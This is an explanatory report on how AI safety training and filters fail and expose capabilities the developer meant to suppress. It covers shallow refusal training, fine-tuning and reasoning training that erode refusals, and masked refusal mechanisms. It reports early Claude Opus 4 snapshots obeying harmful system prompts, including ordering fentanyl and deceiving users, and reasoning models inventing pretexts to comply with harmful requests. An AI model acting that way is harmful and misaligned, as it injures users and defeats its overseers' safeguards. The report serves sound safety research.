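# How Safeguard Failures Expose Suppressed Capabilities in AI Models

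## What does it mean to suppress a capability in an AI model?

A suppressed capability is something an AI model can still do but that its developer has used training or filters to stop it from doing for users. For example, on June 9, 2026, the AI company Anthropic launched one model under two names, Claude Fable 5 for the general public and Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of vetted partners, with different safeguards. A safeguard is any measure a developer takes to stop a model from giving harmful help. Fable 5 comes with programs that detect requests about hacking, biology, chemistry and some other topics, and send them to an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic lifted the hacking safeguards for the Mythos partners, who defend critical software. Fable 5 is as skilled at breaking into computer systems as Mythos 5, but the public cannot use that skill.

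Other developers also release models this way. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) names three developers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, that put extra protections on new models because they could not rule out through their own tests that the models would help someone make a biological weapon. These protections were tighter security, deployment controls and real-time monitoring, none of which removes anything from a model. Anthropic temporarily suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then restored them, and has kept the design since. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026), published in November, again describes one underlying model under two names.

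### How a model comes by its abilities and its refusals

A language model is a very large collection of numbers called weights. Each weight sets the strength of a connection between two simple processing nodes, which are arranged in layers that text passes through. During training, an algorithm changes the weights slightly whenever the model makes a mistake, so that its next attempt is better. Nobody writes the skills in by hand, so nobody has a list of where each one is stored. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, still describes the inner workings of models as poorly understood. A developer who wants to remove a particular skill therefore can't simply look it up and delete it.

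Most of a model's knowledge comes from pretraining, the first and by far the most expensive stage. Developers train the model on billions or trillions of examples, much of it text from the internet, for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which has broad knowledge but no particular tendency to be helpful or careful. Some of that knowledge is dangerous. Training on virology papers, for example, may make a model better at helping with harmful biology, but the same papers also make it useful to someone working on a vaccine.

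After pretraining, safety training teaches the model to decline harmful requests. Developers show it examples of good answers, including refusals. They also have people rate its answers, then adjust the weights to make the kinds of answers people rated highly more likely. Some also write attacks against their own model and train it to withstand them. All of this changes the same weights that pretraining set, but takes far less computing than pretraining. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members build these models. According to its *Issue Brief* (2025) on biological misuse, safety training changes surface behaviour but leaves the underlying capabilities as they were, and further training on a targeted set of examples can undo it.

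When a model refuses a request, its weights generate text declining it where they could have generated an answer. People also use "refusal" for a block by software outside the model, which steps in before the model can answer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the June models explains that in Fable 5's apps, a request that trips the safeguards goes to Opus 4.8 and the user gets a notice. For developers who connect their own software to the model, the request is blocked by default and returned with a reason for the "refusal", although Fable 5 itself has declined nothing. Such a block can fail while the model's own refusals still work, and the reverse can also happen.

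### What a model can do, what it tends to do, and what a user can get

Much confusion about AI safety comes from failing to distinguish a model's capability, its tendency and a user's access. Capability is what the model can do when skilled people try to get its best performance and nothing blocks them. Tendency is what it does when someone simply asks. Access is what a particular person can get from it through the product they are using.

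European regulation draws nearly the same lines. According to the encyclopedia entry *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Union's code calls for developers of general-purpose models to consider a model's "capabilities, propensities, and affordances". *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, by the law firm BCLP, lists skill at offensive hacking as a capability, and lawlessness and a poor fit with human intentions as propensities. Affordances match access less closely, because they include whatever the model's surroundings make possible for the model as well as for its user.

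Fable 5 and Mythos 5 come close to a controlled experiment in suppressing a capability, because their weights are identical and only their safeguards differ. Anthropic found Mythos 5 far ahead of Opus 4.8 on tests of writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw). Fable 5 scored about the same as Opus 4.8 on hacking tests, because its safeguards handed blocked requests to Opus 4.8, which was in effect the model being tested. When Anthropic turned the handover off, so that blocked requests stopped instead, Fable 5 made no progress on the tasks. An outside partner also sent it one-off requests for help with cyberattacks, and it complied with none of them. The Fable 5 results measure users' access to the model's hacking ability, though somebody who saw only those results would conclude that the model can't hack. They mostly reflect the access of a user who isn't trying very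 hard, since the tests in which Fable 5 made no progress included no attempts to get around the safeguards.

Fable 5 is effectively equal to Mythos 5 outside the blocked topics. In Anthropic's early data, the public had this equivalent model for more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions, which involved no handover.

Mythos also has safety training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the September successors, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, describes Mythos 5.1 in one place as having no safeguards and in another as having more permissive ones. The second description fits the test results better, because Mythos 5.1 refused malicious coding and computer-use requests about as often as other recent Claude models. It could hardly have done so without safety training. To test what a model can do without that training, laboratories keep an internal helpful-only version that never learned to refuse. Anthropic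 used one, for instance, to measure how well Mythos 5.1 could run a political or commercial manipulation campaign.

A model's tendency to refuse can change even when its weights don't. In the same round of tests, Mythos 5.1 gave bad answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models. It did better on Anthropic's chat site, where the company adds written safety instructions to every conversation. A refusal rate therefore describes a model together with its instructions, and the same weights may behave differently in another company's product.

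Access varies by user. At the June launch, Anthropic planned to give some biology researchers a version with the biology and chemistry safeguards off and the hacking safeguards still on. A researcher in that programme who asked about designing a viral shell for gene therapy would get an answer from the full model, while a member of the public asking the same question would most likely get one from Opus 4.8. Neither would get the full model's answer if they asked how to exploit a software flaw.

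### Where a safeguard can sit

Bengio and colleagues distinguish between preventing a model from acquiring a dangerous capability and training a model that has one to resist misuse. Only the first would leave nothing for a safeguard failure to expose. In practice, developers rely on the second, together with software around the model. The Frontier Model Forum compared its members' published safety frameworks in July 2025 and found that all of them included refusal training and automated monitoring of requests and answers, which leave the capability in place. Only some included data filtering, which keeps dangerous material out of the training data, or unlearning, which is training meant to delete particular knowledge from a finished model. The Forum still classed unlearning as experimental.

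The effect of a safeguard failure depends on the stage at which the safeguard was applied. Data filtering comes first. If it works, the model never learns the dangerous knowledge, so a later failure can't expose it. If it fails, because dangerous documents slipped through or the model pieced the knowledge together from harmless ones, the model has some or all of the capability, and its developer may wrongly believe that it doesn't.

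Safety training and unlearning both change a model's weights. When safety training fails, the model answers a request it should have declined, with the full capability it gained in pretraining. Unlearning tries to remove the capability itself, but anything it only hides can return in the same way.

Filters sit outside the model and are usually classifiers, which are separate and generally smaller AI systems that check requests or answers and block those they classify as harmful. A classifier doesn't change the main model's weights, so when it fails, the model's abilities and its tendency to refuse stay the same. The model may still refuse a harmful request that gets past the classifier. How much protection this provides depends on how often the model refuses without a filter, which is a reason to measure that tendency separately.

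Developers can also use fallback, which sends a blocked request to a less capable model, as with Fable 5. Unlike the other arrangements, fallback relies on the responding model being unable to do the task. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Opus 4.8, the fallback model for Fable 5, lacks the reasoning ability to carry out the high-risk requests it receives. If that is right, Opus 4.8 could try to answer all of them without exposing Fable 5's capabilities.

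Access rules, such as identity checks, approved lists and limits by country, determine who may use which version of a model. If a check lets the wrong person through, that person gets a version with fewer filters, working as intended. Theft of the weights is the extreme case, because filters and access rules run on the company's computers and a thief would have only the safety training to overcome. Anthropic judged in the June system card that a sophisticated, well-funded state making a determined attempt could have a significant chance of reaching Mythos 5's biological capabilities without safeguards, for example by stealing the weights, but it did not think such states were making this a priority. Anyone can download, run and change the weights of an open-weight model without stealing them.

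The last safeguard is log review, which happens after the model's answers have gone out. For Fable 5, Mythos 5 and later models of similar strength, Anthropic keeps all traffic for 30 days, partly to catch attacks that are spread over many requests and look harmless one at a time. Review can't prevent the initial leak, but it lets a company close an account or repair a filter. If the review fails, the leak continues.

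Developers often combine these measures, an approach called defence in depth. They hope the layers fail independently, so that a request that gets past one still faces another. Whether the layers do fail independently depends on the system, and one mistake by the developer can disable several at once.

### Faults, misses and bypasses

Safeguards can fail in different ways, as an airport metal detector illustrates. A fault occurs when a technical error leaves a safeguard missing, switched off or damaged, such as when a cleaner unplugs the detector overnight and nobody notices in the morning. A miss occurs when a safeguard runs as designed but gives the wrong result, such as when a working detector stays silent as a traveller walks through with a forgotten pocketknife. A bypass, also called a jailbreak, occurs when someone deliberately gets around a safeguard, such as when a traveller studies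 the detector and packs a blade so that it goes undetected.

An AI safeguard has a fault when an engineer turns off a classifier for maintenance and forgets to turn it back on, or when a training run accidentally damages a model's refusals. A miss occurs when a working classifier mistakes a dangerous chemistry question for homework and lets it through, even if the person asking meant no harm. Blocking a harmless question is a false alarm. Anthropic accepted extra false alarms with Fable 5 by tuning its safeguards to be so cautious that they sometimes caught innocent requests, though they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions.

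Misses and bypasses are not sharply distinct. Someone may stumble on a wording that a classifier lets through, which is a miss, and then use it again on purpose, which is a bypass. The classifier makes the same error both times. Only the user's intention has changed, and that may not be clear from a log.

The rest of this report focuses on safeguard faults and misses because they can expose a capability without anyone attacking the system. It also uses bypasses as evidence. When someone gets a blocked answer out of a model, the quality of that answer indicates how much of the capability remained under the safeguard.

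## Why does the capability remain after safety training?

Safety training grades a model on what it writes, and a model can score well without losing any knowledge. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe the general problem in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of models: "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". A model trained to refuse questions about nerve agents could meet that requirement by losing its knowledge of the chemistry, or by changing how its answers begin, which takes a much smaller change to its weights.

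### What safety training rewards

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability, based on all the text so far. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. So if training makes the first token of a 300-token harmful answer 1,000 times less likely and doesn't change the probabilities of the other 299, the whole answer becomes 1,000 times less likely.

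Safety training often begins with supervised fine-tuning on example refusals. For each token of a refusal, the training algorithm computes a loss of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave that token, and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. If the model gives "cannot" a 1% chance of following "I", the loss is 4.6. At 50% the loss is 0.7, and at 99% it is 0.01. The algorithm therefore changes the model most at tokens the model was unlikely to produce. In a refusal, these are mostly the opening tokens, because pretraining has already taught the model how a sentence beginning "I cannot help with" tends to continue.

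Many developers then train on people's ratings, a method known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A second model learns from the ratings and scores the main model's practice answers. From that score, the reward, developers normally subtract a penalty for drifting away from the original model:

training score = reward − β × drift

Drift here is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of ln(new probability ÷ original probability) over the answers the new model writes. It is zero when the two models agree exactly, and β sets how strongly training penalizes it. The penalty protects the model's usefulness, since a model that drifts far while being trained for reward can lose skills that people want. It also discourages changes that earn no extra reward. *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability* (2025) lists the penalty among the causes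 of narrow safety training, along with people's habit of putting the "no" first when they refuse and the strong influence of early tokens on later ones.

A common alternative, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), does without the scoring model. Developers supply a refusal and a harmful answer to the same request, and the algorithm minimises

−ln σ( β × [ ln(new ÷ original probability of the refusal) − ln(new ÷ original probability of the harmful answer) ] )

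where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The original model is the yardstick in both ratios. A model can bring this loss down by making the refusal's first token likelier and the harmful answer's first token rarer, without touching the rest of either.

Safety training gives a model little practice at refusing once it has started to comply with a harmful request. As Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) point out in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, people don't naturally write examples in which an answer starts helping with a crime and then refuses. In RLHF, such openings become rare as the model learns to refuse from the start. If only one in 1,000 practice answers opens with something other than a refusal, only that answer can teach the model what to do after such an opening.

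Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) proved in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* that the learning signal in both supervised fine-tuning and DPO shrinks at later tokens, provided the original model is nearly certain how the text continues. They measured this certainty in Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions but settled at around 0.5, so in practice the signal probably weakens at later tokens but doesn't disappear.

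*Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?* (Young, 2026) reached a stronger result for training that scores the harm of whole answers. The training signal at each token depends on whether the choice of that token changes the expected harm of the finished answer. Once the text so far has settled how harmful the answer will be, the signal is exactly zero. How much this explains depends on how early that happens. A long technical answer may become more dangerous with every correct step, so the signal could last longer there than in an answer to a crude request.

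The preference data may add to the effect. Qi, Qiu and colleagues found in *Shallow Preference Signals* that the difference between a preferred answer and a rejected one often lies in the early tokens.

### The wrapper hypothesis

The best-known experiments come from two earlier papers, both on models far weaker than today's. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (Jain, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) used models so small and artificial that the researchers knew exactly which skills each one had. They trained a model to count certain letters in a string, usually *a*, and then fine-tuned it to count *b*. In some versions, they gave every fine-tuning example exactly one more *b* than *a*, so the model could take a shortcut and get the right answer by counting *a* as before and adding one.

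The model seems to have learned just that. When Jain and colleagues deleted between 5 and 15 of the neurons whose removal most helped the old task, the model went back to counting *a* and got worse at counting *b*. They called the added part a wrapper, a small, local change on top of a skill that still works. A simple classifier could also read the number of *a*s from the fine-tuned model's internal activity, although the model no longer reported it. When they retrained the model on its old task, it recovered perfect accuracy within about 3,000 steps, and in some versions within 1,000. A comparison model that had only learned to count *b* needed 4,500 steps and a higher learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights).

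Because counting letters is very different from chemistry, the researchers repeated the test on models that write short children's stories. They fine-tuned these models to stop writing plot twists. One fine-tuned model then put twists in 12% of its stories, the same share as a control model whose pretraining had contained no stories with twists. But after both were trained for 30 steps to write twists, the fine-tuned model put them in 56% of its stories and the control in 31%. By 3,000 steps the control had caught up. The fine-tuned model's head start is what one would expect if the earlier fine-tuning had suppressed the skill without removing it.

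The wrapper hypothesis doesn't hold for every kind of fine-tuning. In one set of artificial models, a higher learning rate altered the underlying computation when there was no shortcut to exploit. Fine-tuning seems to produce a wrapper when the learning rate is low and the model can reuse an old skill. Fine-tuning, including ordinary safety training, often uses learning rates ten to a thousand times lower than pretraining. That makes the hypothesis plausible for large models, but these experiments don't establish it for them.

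### The first few words

Qi and colleagues looked for the same thing in real chat models. They gave 330 harmful requests to Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, before and after safety training, and used GPT-4 to judge whether the answers were harmful. The safety-trained Llama model opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. The version without safety training gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests.

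They then made the models without safety training begin their answers with a refusal phrase and continue from there. Depending on the phrase, the share of harmful answers fell to between 2.1% and 16.4% for Llama, and from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1% for Gemma. The models had already learned how a refusal continues from the text they were trained on, so safety training could achieve most of its visible effect by supplying the first few words.

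Qi and colleagues took a harmful answer to each request and compared, token by token, a model's predictions before and after safety training. The predictions differed much more over the first few tokens than later in the answer, where they were nearly the same. Once an answer got past its opening without a refusal, the safety-trained models' rate of harmful output rose from near zero to over 50%.

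A small calculation shows what this means when a safeguard breaks. To a first approximation,

chance of a harmful answer = chance of a non-refusing opening × chance of a harmful continuation

Suppose a model has a 0.001 chance of starting its reply to a harmful request without refusing, and a 0.8 chance of then giving a harmful answer. The chance of a harmful answer is the product of the two, or 8 in 10,000. If a fault raises the first figure to 0.2, the chance becomes 1,600 in 10,000, which is 200 times higher, even though the second figure is unchanged and the model has gained no new knowledge. These numbers are invented, and the formula leaves out harmful answers that begin with a refusal, but the example shows how a model can do well on safety tests even when a small change could make it give harmful answers far more often.

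Work since then has mostly confirmed that safety training strongly affects how a response begins. In *Logit-Gap Steering* (2025, updated October 2026), Li and Liu compared a model's score for the most likely first token of a refusal with its score for the most likely first token of an agreement. Across three model families, safety training widened the gap in favour of refusal on 97.5% to 99.8% of toxic prompts. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) presents this pattern as part of a broader claim that reinforcement learning mainly changes how often a model uses abilities it gained in pretraining. The evidence for that claim comes from reasoning training, and applying it to safety training is an inference.

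Lyu and colleagues found that a model can turn to harmful content even after a long stretch of refusal, so the opening of a response isn't the only weak point. They argue that the underlying problem is that a model tends to continue whatever kind of text it is already in.

*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, cautions that Qi and colleagues' results don't establish that all safety-trained models share one shallow structure. This seems right, because the token-by-token comparisons come from open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion weights. They can't show how deep the training goes in a model like Claude Fable 5.

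Unsafe behaviour can remain even in models trained to reason about a request before they start to answer it. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, trained small models to copy the safety reasoning of stronger ones. The small models learned to reason but still gave some unsafe answers, which were closer than the safe answers to what the models would have written before the training. When Pathmanathan and Huang drew eight answers to each request and kept the one least like the earlier model's, attack success fell by 28% to 35% on average across three benchmarks. The old behaviour had remained alongside the new reasoning, and chance partly determined which appeared.

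### Refusals can be hidden too

So far, the hidden capability has been a dangerous skill. Several newer studies find that a model can also keep its ability to refuse while something else in the model stops that ability from working.

Li, Si and colleagues (2026), in *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms*, studied versions of Llama and Qwen that had been heavily trained on step-by-step reasoning from DeepSeek-R1. On one benchmark, the two models gave harmful answers to 33% and 45% of requests, notably more than ordinary safety-trained models from the same families. Li, Si and colleagues suspected that the mechanisms for reasoning were suppressing the refusals. When they disabled neurons that mattered for reasoning but not for safe answers, harmful answers dropped clearly. Disabling a random 20% of neurons made no difference.

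The random control matters because it counts against the idea that any damage makes a model look safer. However, the researchers chose which neurons to spare using data built from one of their two test sets. This may make the result on that set look better than it should, though harmful answers also fell on the other set. They also note that these reasoning models did not start from safety-trained ones. Some of what resurfaced may therefore be the ordinary knowledge of refusals that Qi and colleagues found in models without safety training.

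In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) observed the masking as it happened. They trained a simple classifier to predict from a model's internal activity whether it was about to refuse, and applied the classifier at every token of the model's reasoning. In well-behaved models, the refusal signal stayed high to the end. In many poorly behaved ones, it rose just as high but collapsed at the last few tokens before the answer. The earlier rise suggests that these models had recognised the request as harmful. Yin and colleagues traced the collapse to a sparse set of attention heads, components that carry information from one part of a text to another. Switching off 3% of these heads brought the success rate of attacks below 10%. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that a model's internal signs of harmful content can also grow clearer as it writes more of a harmful answer.

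The most detailed evidence comes from *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations* (Swain and Dutta, 2026), which studied features in five Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. Features are patterns of internal activity that researchers can isolate and often interpret. About 99% of a model's features are inactive on any given prompt. Some are inactive because nothing in the prompt activates them. Others would be active if other features weren't suppressing them, and Swain and Dutta found that these include features needed for refusal. In successful bypasses, suppression of the most affected safety features increased two- to fourfold, and their activity fell by as much as 80%. Because this alone showed only a correlation, Swain and Dutta also strengthened the suppressing features directly without changing the prompt. The models then complied with harmful requests more often, while strengthening random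 features had no such effect.

In the worked example, this kind of masking raises the first figure, the chance of a non-refusing opening, but leaves the dangerous knowledge and the ability to refuse intact. It can also reduce the data needed for a repair. Yin and colleagues retrained models on the 1.7% of the usual safety data where the collapse was steepest, and got improvements comparable to those from the full set.

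### Could earlier or deeper training change this?

If safety training is shallow because it comes late and mostly rewards the right opening, developers could try to change its timing or what it rewards. Qi and colleagues tried the second. They further trained a Llama model on 256 examples in which an answer starts out harmful and then breaks off into a refusal, mixed with ordinary requests to keep the model useful. Among answers that had already begun harmfully, the share that stayed harmful fell from as much as 57.0% to 4.5%, with little loss of general quality. This lowers the second figure in the worked example. If that figure were 0.05 instead of 0.8, the same fault would produce harmful answers 1% of the time instead of 16%.

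*ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a design in which the model assesses a request before deciding how to respond. The changes from training spread across the whole assessment, peak near the decision, and then fade as the trained and untrained models converge again. Even this deeper training therefore leaves much of the model's later text as it was, although the paper reports that the replies became more resistant.

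In *Safety Mid-Training*, Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) added a stage between pretraining and the usual safety training. They had each base model write out what the user wants, which facts matter and what an answer could lead to, for both harmful and ordinary requests. They then trained the model on this text, about 200 million tokens in all. Attack success rates on three Qwen3 models fell by 72% to 81%. For the model with 4 billion weights, the rate fell from 34.1% to 6.6%, while the average score on general tasks rose from 47.6 to 73.1.

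The timing of the reasoning data seems to matter. Attack success stayed at 22.8% when Zhao and colleagues used the data for ordinary fine-tuning, against 7.5% when they used the same data in mid-training. The gains from mid-training also lasted when later training ignored safety, even though such training often weakens a model's refusals. Without mid-training, the 4-billion-weight model was 13.2 points less safe after reinforcement learning on general tasks alone than after reinforcement learning that also covered safety, but with mid-training the difference was 1.4 points.

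These are the most encouraging figures in this line of work, but they measure how often a model complies. Zhao and colleagues didn't test whether the dangerous knowledge was gone, and since general ability went up, there is little reason to think it was. Mid-training appears to strengthen a model's habit of refusing. The same is probably true of the method in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which adds synthetic text to pretraining to make models better behaved from the start. The paper finds that this complements later safety training and only slightly reduces general ability.

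How well the safety habit holds up depends on what happens to the model afterwards. In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) inserted short verdicts of "safe" or "unsafe" throughout the pretraining text, so that their models learned to check their own writing as they went. After a model with 1.7 billion weights was fine-tuned on harmful examples, attacks succeeded 7% of the time if the provider could mix in some safety data and control how the model ran, and 79.5% of the time without those two protections. Nobody can count on either protection once the weights are public. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) found similar partial protection. After fine-tuning on risky advice, models that had gone through a preparatory stage misbehaved on 21% of related tests, compared with 49% for models that hadn't.

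The strongest evidence against relying on earlier training comes from *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026). The researchers invented a charter of fair-dealing rules for a dispatcher of trading ships and trained the model GLM-4.5-Air on 190 million tokens of text about it. They then fine-tuned the model on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice. In later tests where the charter and profit led to different choices, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When 164 of the fine-tuning examples (2%) favoured profit over the charter, it followed the charter 13% of the time.

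Zhao and colleagues tested later training that left safety out, whereas the 164 examples contradicted what the model had learned. That difference may explain much of the gap between the two results, though following a shipping charter also differs from refusing to help with a weapon. When Baines and colleagues talked to the two versions of the model, the one that had switched to profit showed as much knowledge of the charter as the other and endorsed it about as often. A few examples had changed the model's behavior without removing its knowledge of the charter.

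## How do training errors and later changes undo a model's refusals?

The best-documented fault in a model's safety training occurred in Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025. Before the release, Anthropic tested snapshots of the model, which are copies saved at different points in its training. Early snapshots would obey harmful instructions from operators, the businesses or developers that build products on the model. Operators give their instructions in a system prompt, which the model reads before the user's first message.

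Anthropic described the problem in the Claude 4 system card. In simulations where a system prompt cast the model as a shopping assistant for illegal online markets, it ordered fentanyl and stolen identities and searched at length for weapons-grade nuclear material. In a more targeted test, system prompts set the model up to deceive and harm its users, for example by selling them sham treatments through a medical advice app. Early snapshots complied "in almost every case".

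The model snapshots normally had a strong aversion to harmful uses, but a system prompt could override it completely. While looking for the cause, Anthropic discovered that it had accidentally left out the only fine-tuning dataset that included harmful system prompts. A likely explanation is that other training had taught the model to follow operators, and only the missing examples would have taught it when not to.

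Anthropic restored the dataset and made several other kinds of changes to its fine-tuning. The final model's compliance rate fell back to the much lower level of earlier Claude models. Anthropic doesn't think the omission was the only cause. The additional changes also suggest this, since restoring the dataset should have been enough if nothing else was wrong. But the company doesn't report how much each change helped, so the omission could account for most of the problem or only a little of it.

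Anthropic gives no separate figure for any loss of usefulness from the repair. Before the repair, Apollo Research, an independent testing group, had examined an early snapshot of the model and advised against deploying it, even inside the company. Anthropic attributed Apollo's findings largely, but not entirely, to the model's obedience to harmful system prompts. It had no results from the same tests on the final model, so it relied on similar scenarios of its own to conclude that the model now behaved roughly like others on the market.

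The same system card reports a second data error. The pretraining text accidentally included about 150,000 transcripts from one of Anthropic's published experiments, without the instructions that explained their fictional setting. An early version of the model sometimes treated details of the fiction as real. Extra training largely removed the problem, but Anthropic can't reliably evaluate Claude Opus 4 with tests based on that experiment.

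Developers have since admitted to other training errors, though not ones known to have removed refusals. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a technical error that went unnoticed for a long time exposed about 8% of the chains of thought of Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 to the reward system. A chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Developers try to keep it out of the reward because a model might otherwise learn to write reasoning that looks good and hides what it is doing. According to Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, OpenAI made a similar mistake and found it only after building a system to scan its past training runs.

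### How new training weakens old training

A model can also lose refusals even when no dataset is missing and the software works as intended. If the new examples include no harmful requests, the training loss does not measure whether the model can still refuse them.

For a single small training step, the effect on refusals is roughly

change in refusal loss ≈ −(learning rate) × (refusal gradient · new-task gradient)

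A gradient lists, for every weight, how much the loss would change if that weight moved slightly. The dot product of the gradients for refusals and a new task multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. The sum is positive if both tasks would mostly push the weights the same way, in which case training on the new task also improves refusals. If the tasks mostly push the weights in opposite directions, the sum is negative, and each step that helps the new task makes refusals a little worse. Over thousands of steps, refusals can get much worse. Researchers call the loss of an old skill while learning a new one catastrophic forgetting.

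Harmless training data may do extra damage because almost all of its requests are ones the model should answer, so the model learns to start its responses by complying. Since a model's refusals depend heavily on its first few words, practice at helping with recipes and spreadsheets could make it more likely to comply with harmful requests too.

### Fine-tuning on harmless data

Businesses often fine-tune a general model on examples from their own work. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) were among the first to measure how this affects refusals, in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat on Alpaca and Dolly, two widely used collections of ordinary instructions and answers. They then gave the models harmful requests and had GPT-4 judge the responses.

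Training on the Alpaca dataset for one pass raised the share of highly harmful answers from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama. Training on Dolly led to lower final rates of 23.9% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 12.1% for Llama. Llama's rate also rose from 0% to 18.8% when the researchers trained it on examples that combined text and images, as a developer might do to build a model that can discuss pictures.

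Fine-tuning weakened refusals of requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning more than other refusals, in both models and with every harmless dataset. Qi, Zeng and colleagues suggest that the original safety training may have covered these topics less thoroughly, or that the difference may come from pretraining. A business that checked its fine-tuned model on only one or two topics could easily miss the weakened refusals.

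To try to restore the refusals, Qi, Zeng and colleagues mixed examples of refusals into the Alpaca data used to fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo. The rate of harmful answers fell from 31.8% to 21.8% with 250 examples and to 19.7% with 500, but it was 22.1% with 1,000. Adding more examples had stopped helping, and the model was still about four times as likely to give a harmful answer as before fine-tuning. The researchers note that the original refusals came from training on human ratings, which a few hundred example refusals may not replace. They left measuring the loss of usefulness to later work.

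The effect has persisted in newer models. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, published in 2026, repeated the Dolly experiment on models of up to 32 billion weights. On a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1, Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.30 after fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-14B scored 0.20 and Qwen2.5-32B scored 0.22, all substantially higher than before. The researchers also fine-tuned copies of the models after pruning weights involved in producing harmful answers. Pruning lowered the score by 88% for the smallest model but by only 32% for the largest, so it is doubtful that pruning would work well for even larger models.

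Fine-tuning on tasks unlike general conversation can also weaken a model's refusals. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports that Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B gave more harmful answers after fine-tuning on school maths problems, on code, or on judging whether a film review is positive. The paper treats this as forgetting and tests methods from continual learning, a field that studies how to teach a network new tasks without losing its ability to do old ones.

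### Training a model to reason

Reasoning training teaches a model to work through a problem in writing before answering. Developers usually do it with maths, science and code, where they can check the answers. The data contains nothing harmful, yet the training can remove far more of a model's refusals than ordinary fine-tuning does.

In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2025) gave 313 harmful requests to open-weight reasoning models and to the models they were built from. The original models gave harmful answers less than 5% of the time, while the reasoning models did so between 60% and 95% of the time. The pattern held for models with 0.6 billion to 32 billion weights and for several kinds of training. One affected model had trained on only about 1,000 science problems and puzzles.

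These models could still recognize harmful requests, classifying 95% to 99% of them as unsafe when Yong and Bach asked directly. In many cases, a model's reasoning described a request as harmful but then included an invented excuse for answering it. For example, the reasoning for a request about stealing customers' card details might include the assumption that the user was a security professional testing a shop's defences, although the user hadn't said so. Yong and Bach call this self-jailbreaking, because the model supplies the pretext that an attacker would normally have to provide. It occurred in 20% to 60% of the harmful answers, depending on the model, so it can't explain all of them.

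To check whether the excuses mattered, the researchers stopped one model at the sentence containing the excuse and had it write that sentence again until the excuse was gone. They measured the model's internal activity before and after. The original sentences made the model markedly more compliant and weakened its internal signs that the request was harmful, while the replacements had almost no effect on either.

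Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, found a smaller and less regular effect. They fine-tuned models on 10,000 worked solutions in maths, code and general reasoning. Harmful answers rose from 10.0% to 20.3% in a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion weights, and from 13.3% to 25.3% in one with 7 billion. They were looking for cases where safety gets worse while reasoning holds up, but this pattern didn't appear in a 14-billion-weight Qwen model or in small Gemma and Ministral models.

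Part of the gap between the two studies may come from how they counted harmful answers. Yong and Bach included any answer that scored 2 or higher on a scale from 1 (completely safe) to 5 (extremely unsafe), while Zhu and colleagues included only answers that fulfilled the request. The models and training data also differed. Reasoning training can clearly weaken refusals, but neither study supports a single figure for how much.

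Zhu and colleagues also examined the internal activity of the two affected models. A simple classifier could still use it to tell harmful requests from harmless ones with 98% accuracy. Before the training, a second classifier could predict whether the model would refuse, but afterwards it did no better than always guessing the more common outcome. The link between recognising harm and refusing had weakened, which fits the excuses that Yong and Bach found.

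The researchers then took the difference between the models' average activity during refusals and during compliance, which gave them a direction that represents refusing. They found a direction for correct reasoning in the same way. In the middle and later layers, the two directions pointed slightly against each other, with an average similarity of about −0.13 on a scale from −1 to 1. Most of the change from reasoning training was therefore unrelated to refusals, but a small part consistently worked against them.

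### What it costs to restore refusals in a reasoning model

Since the affected models still recognise harmful requests, a repair may only have to reconnect that recognition to the decision to refuse. Zhu and colleagues tried to protect the connection during training, by adding a penalty:

training loss = reasoning loss + γ × average squared shift along the refusal direction

Here γ sets the strength of the penalty, which leaves the model free to change in every other direction. Harmful answers fell back to 10.0% in the smaller model and 11.3% in the larger one. In the smaller model, the first attempt failed because the shift persisted in layers that the penalty didn't cover, so the researchers had to extend it. Scores on a test of graduate-level science were 3.8 and 2.0 points lower than those of the original models, and 2.7 and 4.4 points lower than after reasoning training without the penalty.

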